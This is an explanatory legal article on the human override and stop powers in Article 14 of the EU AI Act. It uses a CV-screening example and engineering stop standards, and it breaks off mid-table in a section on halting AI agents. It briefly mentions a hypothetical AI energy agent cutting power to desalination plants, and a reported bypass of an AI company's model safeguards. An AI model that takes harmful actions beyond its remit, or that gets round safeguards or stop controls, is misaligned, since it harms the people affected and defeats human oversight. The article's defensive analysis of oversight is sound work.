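# Override and stop rights for human overseers under the EU AI Act

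## What does the AI Act require, from whom and from when?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices and sets detailed requirements, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems must build them so that a person can monitor them during use, refuse or overturn their output, and stop them safely.

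Suppose a recruiter at a logistics company receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job, and a screening tool sorts them. The tool marks one applicant "reject", although she has eleven years of relevant experience. The recruiter suspects that the tool treated her two years of parental leave as unemployment, and wants to shortlist her anyway.

The Act gives each party in this scene a role, and the European Commission's online guide to the Act has the definitions on its *Article 3* page. The software company is the provider because it developed the tool, or had someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The logistics company is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority and in a professional capacity. The recruiter is the overseer, for whom the Act has no defined term. Article 14 refers only to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

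An employer that builds a screening tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. An employer can also become a provider without writing much software, by repurposing a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. As a provider, such an employer must design the system so that its own recruiters can oversee it as Article 14 requires.

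The tool is high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as an example. A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Software that guides a surgical robot could qualify this way.

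A high-risk recruitment tool remains high-risk even if it only makes suggestions and a recruiter always makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not itself affect classification, because it cannot change what the system is for. It matters only indirectly, when a provider claims an exemption for a system that performs, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The human's part in the process can then help to show that the task is narrow. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, as tools that score applicants usually do.

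### The structure of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. The recruiter's power to overrule the tool appears near the end of the fourth, and the earlier paragraphs determine how effective that power is.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. A vendor whose tool emails rejections before anyone can see them therefore has a problem under paragraph 1 from the first sale, even if every rejection is sound.

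Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as discrimination in recruitment. This covers risks from both the intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider cannot use it to justify weaker testing.

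Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a button that moves an applicant back to the shortlist. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read every CV that the tool rejects. The provider may use either type or both, but must identify the measures before the system goes on the market. It cannot just tell the deployer that it is responsible for human oversight and leave it to work out what that involves.

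Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that the tool performs badly on foreign diplomas.
- (b) remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a rank, a probability or a percentage of matching keywords.
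- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or else to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the override power.
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state, meaning one in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it creates an unacceptable risk. This is the stop power.

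Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A recruiter who has seen a screening tool get two hundred applications right may accept its next rejection without opening the CV.

The order of the list makes practical sense, because a recruiter who does not know what the score means has little basis for overriding it, and one who has stopped looking at CVs will not notice that there is anything to override. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, takes a similar approach in a 2026 commentary. According to the summary of her chapter in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the article's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

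The provider must enable all five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and nobody yet knows how much those words allow a provider to leave out. A stop button is less pressing on a tool that ranks CVs overnight than on a system that controls a water supply. It is harder to see when a provider could properly leave out the override power, because point (d) covers "any particular situation".

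Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under Union or national law.

### Why "right" is a loose word

The recruiter's "right" to override rests on duties that the AI Act places on the provider and the deployer. Article 14 is a product requirement that binds the provider. It uses the word "right" only in the phrase "fundamental rights", which refers to the rights of people the system might harm. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article gives the overseer a personal claim against either company.

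If the tool has no way to reverse a rejection, the vendor may have broken Article 14. If it has one but the recruiter's manager reprimands anyone who uses it, the employer may have broken Article 26. The recruiter cannot go to court under the Act to demand an override function or to have the reprimand withdrawn. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, because Article 85 allows complaints from anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed. The authority may then act against the company, but she has to look to employment law for a remedy of her own.

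"Power" is a better word than "right", because it describes something that other people have a duty to give the overseer. Fink's work on public authorities describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which in her view sets them up for failure. The distinction matters to people in that position because Article 14 gives them no means of insisting on the conditions that would make their responsibility fair.

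The rejected applicant, by contrast, has rights of her own. Article 86 of the Act entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with some exceptions, has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If an employer lawfully leaves such a decision entirely to automated processing on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles the applicant to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome.

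Even so, the applicant has no right to an override. She can demand an explanation and, under the GDPR, human review of her case, but the reviewer may agree with the tool.

### Where the wording came from

The stop power has a longer history than the override power. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, with a model licence for designers in its annex. Under the licence, designers should build in obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches, consistent with reasonable design objectives. The resolution was a request to the Commission for legislation and did not bind manufacturers.

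The Commission and its advisers took the next steps, which *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces in detail. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission did not yet use the term "human oversight", but it wanted people to be able to retrace how a system had reached a decision. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up, gave a fuller account of human oversight in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

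Those guidelines contain early versions of both powers. Under what they call "human-in-command", people can decide not to use a system in a particular situation and can override its decisions. Their checklist for developers also includes questions about a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, and about whether that procedure ends the process entirely, ends part of it or hands control to a human. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and, as Griesel and Matschak note, accepted that more intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision.

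The Commission took up the guidelines in its 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out several possible forms of oversight. A human might have to approve an output before it took effect, might review it afterwards, or might monitor the system in operation and be able to intervene or switch it off. The designer might also set limits at which the system hands the decision over to a person.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 turned this material into a draft Article 14. Its override clause was almost word for word the one now in force. Its stop clause ended with the "stop" button "or a similar procedure" and did not mention a safe state. Parliament added the safe state in its amendments of June 2023, together with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. The final text of 2024 kept the safe state and dropped the exception. It also lowered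 the standard for overseers' knowledge. The proposal would have required them to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the law requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

One difficulty remained through all these drafts. Griesel and Matschak point out that companies buy such systems to save effort through autonomous decisions, and that it is unclear how a provider can combine this with intensive human supervision. The logistics company bought its tool so that nobody would have to read 400 CVs. If a recruiter must read every CV to oversee the tool, the company loses much of the effort it hoped to save.

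### When the rules apply

None of these requirements binds anyone yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. Days before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

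| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products that need third-party assessment, and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same older systems, if intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
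| Machinery | Not directly; matching rules are due under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable but did not change the content of Article 14. The European Commission's online version of the Act, based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the amendment altered, and none are in this article.

The requirements for regulated products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular requirements of the Act can cease to apply. Article 14 is one of the provisions it may limit this way. The legislators have already gone further for machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so a factory worker's power to stop an AI-controlled machine will come from that law.

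The rule for older systems could matter more in practice than the delay. It applies to each type and model of system, not to each unit sold. If the vendor lawfully sold its screening tool to even one customer before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", including deployers. A private employer that buys the unchanged model in 2029 would therefore have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer for it, and its recruiters might have no power to override it.

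It is unclear how much a system can change before it loses the exemption. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, whereas the article refers to "significant changes in their designs". A recital of the 2024 Act treats the two phrases as equivalent in substance. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the formal check against the high-risk requirements), and an older system may never have had such an assessment. This uncertainty matters to vendors that retrain their models every few months, because retraining could count as a change that ends the exemption.

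It is also unclear when applicants gain the right to an explanation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. The right is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a screening tool high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The more cautious reading is that applicants must wait until then.

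Because the requirements do not yet apply, no authority has penalised anyone under Article 14 and no court has interpreted it in a dispute. The European Commission has not yet issued guidelines on the high-risk requirements or on deployers' duties. Those guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines on classification. Until the Court does so, any account of what an overseer may do has to rest on the Act's wording, related law such as the GDPR, and scholarship.

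## What does it mean to disregard, override or reverse an output?

Article 14(4)(d) lets the overseer decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't define any of these verbs. The last three overlap in everyday English, so a provider might ask whether a single button could cover all three.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately. The contents list that DIN published has one clause for each. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. The standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites a final version in the Official Journal.

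The main difference between the four options is timing, as the example of the recruiter and the applicant marked "reject" shows.

The earliest option is not to use the system. The recruiter decides to assess an application herself, before the tool has scored it or before she looks at the score. She might do this when the CV is in a language the tool handles badly. The software must let her open the CV and move the applicant to interview without a score. If the interview calendar accepts only scored applicants, she has no real choice. Even when the software allows it, a score she has already seen may influence how she reads the CV. Non-use differs from halting the whole system because the tool keeps running for everyone else.

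A recruiter who disregards a candidate's score gives it no weight. The interface needs to do little more than show her the full CV, so that she has something else to base her decision on. Disregarding the output only works if it is advice. If the software emails rejections at midnight unless someone changes the status, a recruiter who ignores the output has in effect accepted it. The score also stays on file, where a colleague may later rely on it.

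The recruiter overrides the output when she replaces it with her own decision, for example by changing "reject" to "shortlist". The rest of the process then has to follow her decision. The applicant must appear on the interview list, and the tool must not restore the old label the next time it ranks the applicants. Recital 73 of the Act supports this. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that the recital calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and that keep it responsive to human intervention. An override does not remove the cause of the error, so the tool will treat the next applicant's parental leave the same way.

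Reversing an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. For example, a recruiter may want to undo a rejection after the email has gone out. The software must let her reopen the application, recover the documents and send a correction to the applicant and to any other system that received the rejection. These steps cannot help if the applicant has already taken another job.

The clause describes what the overseer must be able to decide, which suggests that the choice among the four options is hers and that a provider must supply all of them. Because the clause joins the options with "or", a provider might argue that it can build a way to reverse rejections and leave out a way to override them before they take effect, but the overseer could not then choose between the two.

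### Applicants whom nobody sees

Suppose a hiring tool ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter's screen shows the top 30. The recruiter can easily override any of those 30 rankings. But if an applicant with eleven years of experience is ranked 212th, the recruiter has to find that applicant before she can override the ranking.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides LLM-based CV screening into five stages. The software extracts structured data from each CV, converts the data into a numerical representation, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. HR staff then make the final decision. If people are involved only at this last stage, the software has already excluded most applicants.

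Signing off on the final decision is a poor substitute for overriding the system's earlier outputs. An HR manager who approves the final hire may never have seen the applicants below the cut-off, so her approval does not reverse their rejection.

Intervening earlier can also achieve more. In the example, the software may have wrongly recorded two years of parental leave on the CV as a gap in employment. Moving the applicant up the list helps only that person. If the recruiter can instead correct the extracted data and have the tool score the CV again, the new score will be based on the right facts. She may also think to check whether other parents have the same false gap in their records.

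When a system ranks 400 applicants and shows the human overseer only the top 30, both the ranking and the cut-off are outputs that she must be able to override under Article 14(4)(d). At a minimum, she needs access to the full list and a way to move the cut-off, although the provision does not expressly require the vendor to show her all 400 applicants.

The vendor may also have to help her find mistakes among the other 370, for example by showing her a random sample of rejected CVs. That duty would come from other parts of Article 14, which require effective oversight and the ability to detect anomalies. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking how the provider tells recruiters about candidates whose scores show no statistically significant difference. A recruiter who knows that the 30th and 31st applicants are practically tied has a reason to check applicants below the cutoff.

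### "In any particular situation"

Griesel and Matschak trace this phrase to the "human-in-command" idea in the 2019 ethics guidelines. Under the phrase, the override power applies to individual cases, so an employer that can only switch the tool off for a whole recruitment campaign does not have it.

The word "any" suggests that the overseer can intervene in every type of case, so a vendor could not, for instance, block overrides of all rejections with a confidence score above 95%. But the opening words of paragraph 4 require the provider to enable the overseer only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it is not obvious how to reconcile this with "any".

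The drafting history is of limited help. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament wanted an explicit proportionality test in paragraph 1, but the negotiators instead put the idea into paragraph 3 and the opening of paragraph 4, without explaining the terms. Griesel and Matschak argue that the demands on oversight will generally have to be high, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

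A provider could read the phrase on proportionality as allowing it to leave out the override power where human intervention would do harm. This reading is plausible for some medical decisions. Griesel and Matschak doubt that a person would do better than the system at those that require great precision or must be made under time pressure. On a narrower reading, proportionality only affects how the provider enables the power, such as how quickly an override must work and how much information must accompany it.

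The narrower reading seems better, because "any" would mean little if a provider could exclude whole classes of situations. Parliament also put its proposed exception for harmful interference, which the final text dropped, in the stop clause and not in the override clause. That placement is weak evidence for the narrower reading, since the legislators may have thought that the general words were enough.

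This reading can still hold for very fast systems. If nobody can override an output in time, a doctor can still decide beforehand not to use the system for a particular patient, and may be able to correct its settings afterwards. Proportionality would then determine which of the four options the provider must develop most fully, and at least one would remain open in every situation. CV-screening tools do not raise this problem, because employers do not need to reject applicants instantly.

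### Can a provider restrict overrides?

A vendor may have good reason to worry that a recruiter could use an override to shortlist a friend or to remove an applicant because of her age. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and people can discriminate too. The vendor might therefore limit overrides to a list of exceptions, require a second signature or demand written reasons. There is no case law yet, so arguments about such limits rest on the wording and purpose of the Act.

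A closed list of reasons for an override is the hardest to defend, because it can only contain problems that the vendor foresaw. Suppose the software accepts an override only for a duplicate application, an unreadable file or an internal candidate. The vendor can argue that this keeps treatment consistent and covers the cases in which people improve on the tool, but the list omits the parental leave error, which nobody foresaw.

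*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives one reason why such gaps are likely. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures but often does not know the context in which the deployer will use the system, and the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate on this. A list with an "other" category would avoid most of the difficulty, provided the software accepts the override when the recruiter selects "other".

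The case for a second signature is stronger, because it guards against favouritism and leaves every decision open to change. Article 14 also refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so an employer could arguably assign oversight to two people jointly.

The overseer must be able to *decide* to override an output. If a recruiter's manager can refuse her override, she can only propose one, and the manager holds the power. EU data protection authorities take a similar view of human involvement under the GDPR. Corrêa and colleagues report that the authorities' guidance distinguishes meaningful oversight from a token gesture by whether the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

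A second signature is easiest to defend if the second person also qualifies as an overseer and the software holds the rejection until both people have decided. Without that hold, the rejection email might go out before the second person decides.

Requiring written reasons interferes least with the power to override. The reasons can reveal that a recruiter overrides the tool only for men, and can help the employer explain its decision to an applicant under Article 86. The objection is that the requirement makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it. If accepting a rejection takes one click and overriding it takes a paragraph, a recruiter with 400 applications has an incentive to accept the tool's rejections.

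The recruiter may also be unable to say exactly what went wrong. Many vendors build their tools on another company's language model, and Punzi and colleagues describe how little such a vendor may know about the model's inner workings. The recruiter could not then meet a requirement to identify the technical error. It is more reasonable to require a short explanation of why the applicant deserves an interview, especially if the override takes effect before she writes it. The vendor could also require reasons for some of the rejections she accepts, which would make the burden more even.

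The vendor builds these limits into the product. An employer might also discourage overrides through its own rules, even if the software allows them, and that raises questions about its duties as a deployer.

### When the output takes effect first

Some tools act before anyone has looked at the output. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes systems in which a person approves each action before it takes effect ("human-in-the-loop") from systems that act by themselves and whose actions a person may reverse later ("human-on-the-loop"). The agency usually recommends prior approval for high-risk uses, even if there are many actions to approve. It does not particularly recommend later reversal, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

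In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump system proposes a dose, and a doctor confirms or adjusts it before the patient receives it. Reversal could not replace this check, because nobody can take back insulin already in the patient's body. In another example, a system proposes amounts of social aid, and a public official validates each one before the authority grants it.

This advice goes further than Article 14. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Act does not appear to impose a general requirement for prior human approval, which was one of the options in the 2020 White Paper. A system that acts before a human approves is therefore not automatically unlawful.

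The system has to leave time for a person to act. A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a Commission-hosted forum, notes that points (d) and (e) assume a window for intervention. Software may record that someone pressed "override" after the action had become irreversible. In recruitment, the vendor can easily create this window by holding each rejection for two days.

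If the rejection has already gone out, it is unclear how far reversal must go. The Act's text favours a narrow reading, because the overseer must be able to reverse the "output", which is only the label or score. The vendor also cannot reopen the employer's vacancy or withdraw an offer made to someone else.

The purpose of Article 14 supports the opposite reading. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise harm to people, and changing a database field after the interviews have finished does not help the applicant.

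The most plausible position lies in between. The provider should make it possible to undo whatever the system did or triggered, including sending the email, deleting a file and transferring the rejection to another database. Returning the applicant to where she stood before the rejection is a matter for the employer and for other areas of law, which may not give her the job either. In *Von Colson* (1984), the Court of Justice held that the EU's sex discrimination directive of the time did not require states to make employers hire applicants they had unlawfully rejected, although any compensation had to be adequate. An effect that cannot be undone is a strong reason to require human approval before the output takes effect.

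### Two people before anyone acts on a match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned supporters, and the system reports a match. The stadium may not turn the visitor away because of the match until two qualified people have separately checked it. The word "separately" suggests that each must form their own view, so a second person who only endorses the first one's conclusion would not satisfy the rule. Recital 73 adds that one of the two can be the person operating the system and that they may work for different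 organisations.

The two-person check in Article 14(5) differs from an override in what happens when people do nothing. A rejection may stand if the recruiter never opens the applicant's file, whereas the visitor gets into the stadium if the employees never look at the match. Both employees must confirm the match before the stadium can act on it, so either one can prevent action. A vendor could not use this rule as a precedent for requiring two signatures for an override, because that would make it harder to depart from the system's output, whereas Article 14(5) makes it harder to act on the output. The check also does not address matches that the system misses.

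The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where Union or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. It removes only the two-person check, and the override power in paragraph 4 remains. Article 26(10) also prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. Still, the exception covers some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage, for example by leading to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

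### What a recruitment tool's designers should ask

Punzi and colleagues have translated the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment tools. They developed the list with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It contains 488 questions, nine of which concern Article 14(4)(d):

- Two ask in which situations it would be right not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
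- Four concern warnings and automatic safeguards. They ask whether the tool can decline to give an output when it is uncertain, how it alerts overseers, whether they can act in time after an alert, and whether the tool suspends itself when uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold.
- One asks whether overseers can act outside predefined exceptional cases, for example by correcting a misread CV or adjusting a ranking.
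- Two ask how the system records overrides and whether people's disagreements with it feed into later updates.

The questions do not specify which answers would satisfy the Act, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the list to future work. The four questions on warnings and safeguards would also do little for the applicant in the example, because the tool misread her parental leave with full confidence and so would neither decline to score her nor send an alert. Her protection depends on the question about acting outside predefined cases, and on a recruiter noticing the mistake.

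Fink's three markers of effective oversight (authority, comprehension and environment) help explain why an override function is not enough. A recruiter has authority if her decision to shortlist the applicant takes effect, and comprehension if she knows what the score means and where the tool tends to fail. Corrêa and colleagues similarly separate the abilities in Article 14(4) into those that help the overseer understand the system and those that let her act on it. Environment covers her working conditions. A recruiter with ten minutes for 400 applications may have a working override button and understand the tool well, but still never reach the 212th applicant.

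Fink also doubts that people are well suited to checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. In the podcast interview that Leiden University summarises, she argues that people are better at providing procedural safeguards, including an "ear" for those affected. For the recruitment tool, this would mean giving rejected applicants an easy way to reach a recruiter who can still reverse the result. The applicant can explain in one sentence that she was on parental leave, while the recruiter might need hours to find the error in a pile of rejected CVs.

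## What does it mean to stop a system in a safe state?

If the recruiter discovers that the screening tool has been misreading parental leave all week, she may want to stop it before it rejects anyone else, since overriding one wrong rejection does not prevent the next. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to enable her to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

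Intervening changes what the system does while it keeps running, whereas interrupting stops it, at least for a time. The recruiter could intervene by holding all rejection emails while the tool goes on scoring, which would protect applicants without delaying the whole campaign. The text joins the two with "or", but as with the override power, it describes what the overseer can choose to do, so a provider that supplies only one takes a legal risk.

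The stop could be a command on a screen, a key switch or a written sequence of steps instead of a physical button. But the word "similar" suggests that the overseer should be able to carry out the procedure herself and that it should take effect promptly. Submitting a form to have the vendor's help desk suspend the service on the next working day would probably not qualify.

### Why a halt is not enough

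Some systems are dangerous to switch off. Parliament's abandoned exception would have limited the stop power where human interference increased the risks. The final text instead requires the stop to be safe, so a provider whose system cannot safely halt at once generally has to design a slower or more orderly way to stop it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one. The term comes from safety engineering, but under the Act it should probably cover more than physical danger, because oversight must also protect fundamental rights. For example, if a benefits system halts and nobody gets paid, the claimants are not safe, even though the halted system poses no physical danger.

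Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. For the screening tool, the vendor could have the mail server enforce an hourly limit on rejections instead of writing the limit into the AI model's instructions. A stop must likewise work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene or stop the system. For example, a recruiter may not know to stop a hiring system if they cannot see that its rejections of applicants with children have tripled since Monday. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Act but do not create duties.

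### How engineers specify a stop

Machine builders have worked on this problem for decades. Two of their main references are the international standards ISO 13850, on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines. If the logistics company also had a robot arm that lifts crates in its warehouse, its engineers would have to specify what triggers a stop, how long the arm takes to halt, what state it ends up in and what must happen before it can restart.

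ISO 13850, as Perez quotes it, requires that a single human action start an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions. Sensors can trigger a protective stop too, for example when someone steps through a light beam. Engineers must also decide who may stop the machine. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but stopping a refinery takes more knowledge. California therefore requires refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

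People must also know that they can use the button. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign caused the faster response, but the first shows that people may not press a stop button even when it is marked and working.

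Engineers compare a system's stopping time with the time it takes for harm to occur. They commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot arm takes half a second to halt after someone crosses a light beam, that person walks 0.8 metres before it stops, so the beam must be at least that far from the arm, plus a margin. The same reasoning applies to software. If a screening tool sends 40 rejections a minute and takes five minutes to halt, it will send 200 more after the recruiter presses "stop".

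**Resulting state.** IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Stop category | What happens | Example with the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut immediately | The brakes engage wherever the arm happens to be |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut | The arm slows along its planned path before the brakes engage |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | The arm holds its position, ready to continue |

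An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause but not an emergency, because the machine still has power and could move again.

Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Someone first has to deal with the cause and then give a separate start command. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. According to Perez, none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

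An episode from June 2026 shows what an orderly restart can look like, though it concerned a US export-control directive, not the AI Act. The AI company Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government pointed to a way around their safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification for controlling automated AI systems (ISO, 2024), addresses similar questions. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and what it takes to transfer control. A catalogue entry by the standards distributor iTeh, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also lists control points, disengagement, side effects and testing among its topics. These topics are a useful checklist for a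 provider, but following the specification gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### A robot, a water network and a benefits office

Cutting the power is often a good way to stop the robot arm. Many industrial robots have brakes that engage when the power fails, so the arm stays where it is. But the engineers still have to consider what the arm is holding and what surrounds it. A suction gripper may drop a crate when it loses power, and a conveyor that keeps running will pile more crates against the motionless arm. A category 1 stop that also halts the conveyor, combined with a gripper that holds its load without power, would prevent both problems.

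In a water network, stopping an AI component may itself cause harm. Suppose the component controls pumps and valves to keep the pressure within safe limits. If it stops, the pressure may fall, and dirty water can seep into leaking pipes. If all the pumps stop at once, the sudden change in pressure can burst a main. The safe state is therefore a network that keeps running without the AI, perhaps with a simple conventional controller that holds the pumps at conservative settings until an operator takes over.

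Chemical plants have a similar problem, because an abrupt stop can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Perez describes how operators plan shutdowns in a fixed order and add several layers of protection. One layer is an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves that brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. This system commonly also moves the plant towards that state if it loses power or its signal. A water company could similarly have the conventional controller take over whenever the AI component stops sending valid commands.

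Handing control to an operator needs as much attention as stopping the AI component. The operator must know the current pressure, which valves are open and what the AI component was about to do. She also needs enough recent practice to run the network by hand. If she needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the conventional controller must be able to keep the network safe for at least that long.

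A stop can also come too late to keep a service running. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent in charge of allocating energy cuts off the power to desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and their capacity returns only over several days. Although the scenario is hypothetical, such dependence on desalination is real, and in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A stop button alone cannot put such a system in a safe state, which has to include a reserve supply of water.

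In a benefits office, stopping a system can cause harm that builds up more slowly. Suppose the office uses an AI service to assess 1,000 applications a day, and an overseer finds that the service is wrongly refusing people with irregular incomes. Stopping it prevents further wrong refusals straight away. But if caseworkers can assess only 200 applications a day by hand, a ten-day stop leaves 8,000 people waiting. If the office can handle 1,200 applications a day once the service is back, clearing the backlog takes another 40 days.

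For this service, a safe state could mean that existing payments continue, no automated refusals go out, urgent cases go to caseworkers first and applicants keep their original application dates. The overseer might do better to intervene than to interrupt the system. If the fault affects only refusals, she could hold those and let the approvals through. But she would need to be confident that the fault doesn't affect approvals, because people paid by mistake may have to repay the money.

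The provider cannot supply the office with caseworkers, but under Article 14(3) it must identify the measures that the deployer is to carry out, and it must describe them in the instructions for use. For a benefits service, those instructions should cover how to process applications by hand and how to find the decisions that the faulty version has already made. If they do not, the office may be unable to use the stop button without seriously disrupting the service.

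### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps using other software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, schedule interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. The Act has no separate category for agents, but they fall within its definition of an AI system. The paper classifies recruitment agents as high-risk.

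Suppose the recruiter stops such an agent halfway through its work. It has sent 60 rejection emails, and another 20 are waiting on the mail server. It has reserved interview slots for ten candidates but has not invited them. It has also asked an agent at another company to check references. Halting the recruitment agent does not settle any of this:

- **Actions in flight.** The mail server may still send the 20 waiting emails. The stop has to reach that queue, or the provider has to build in a delay during which the recruiter can empty it.
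- **Partly completed transactions.** The ten reservations block the calendar although no candidate knows about them. Within a single database, software can often cancel an unfinished transaction automatically. When the work runs across several companies' services, the agent needs a planned way to finish or undo each step.
- **Delegated sub-tasks.** The other company's agent may continue checking references. The stop signal has to reach it, and the recruiter needs confirmation that it has stopped. Permissions that expire after an hour would limit the damage if the signal never arrives.

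A list of unfinished work would help the recruiter with all three. She may also want to intervene without fully stopping the system, such as by holding the emails while unrelated work continues.

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent. Different organisations usually control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something unresolved.

| Where the halt occurs | Who usually controls it | What remains |
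|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | Work through any other connections |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The possibility of starting the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and requests it has already sent |
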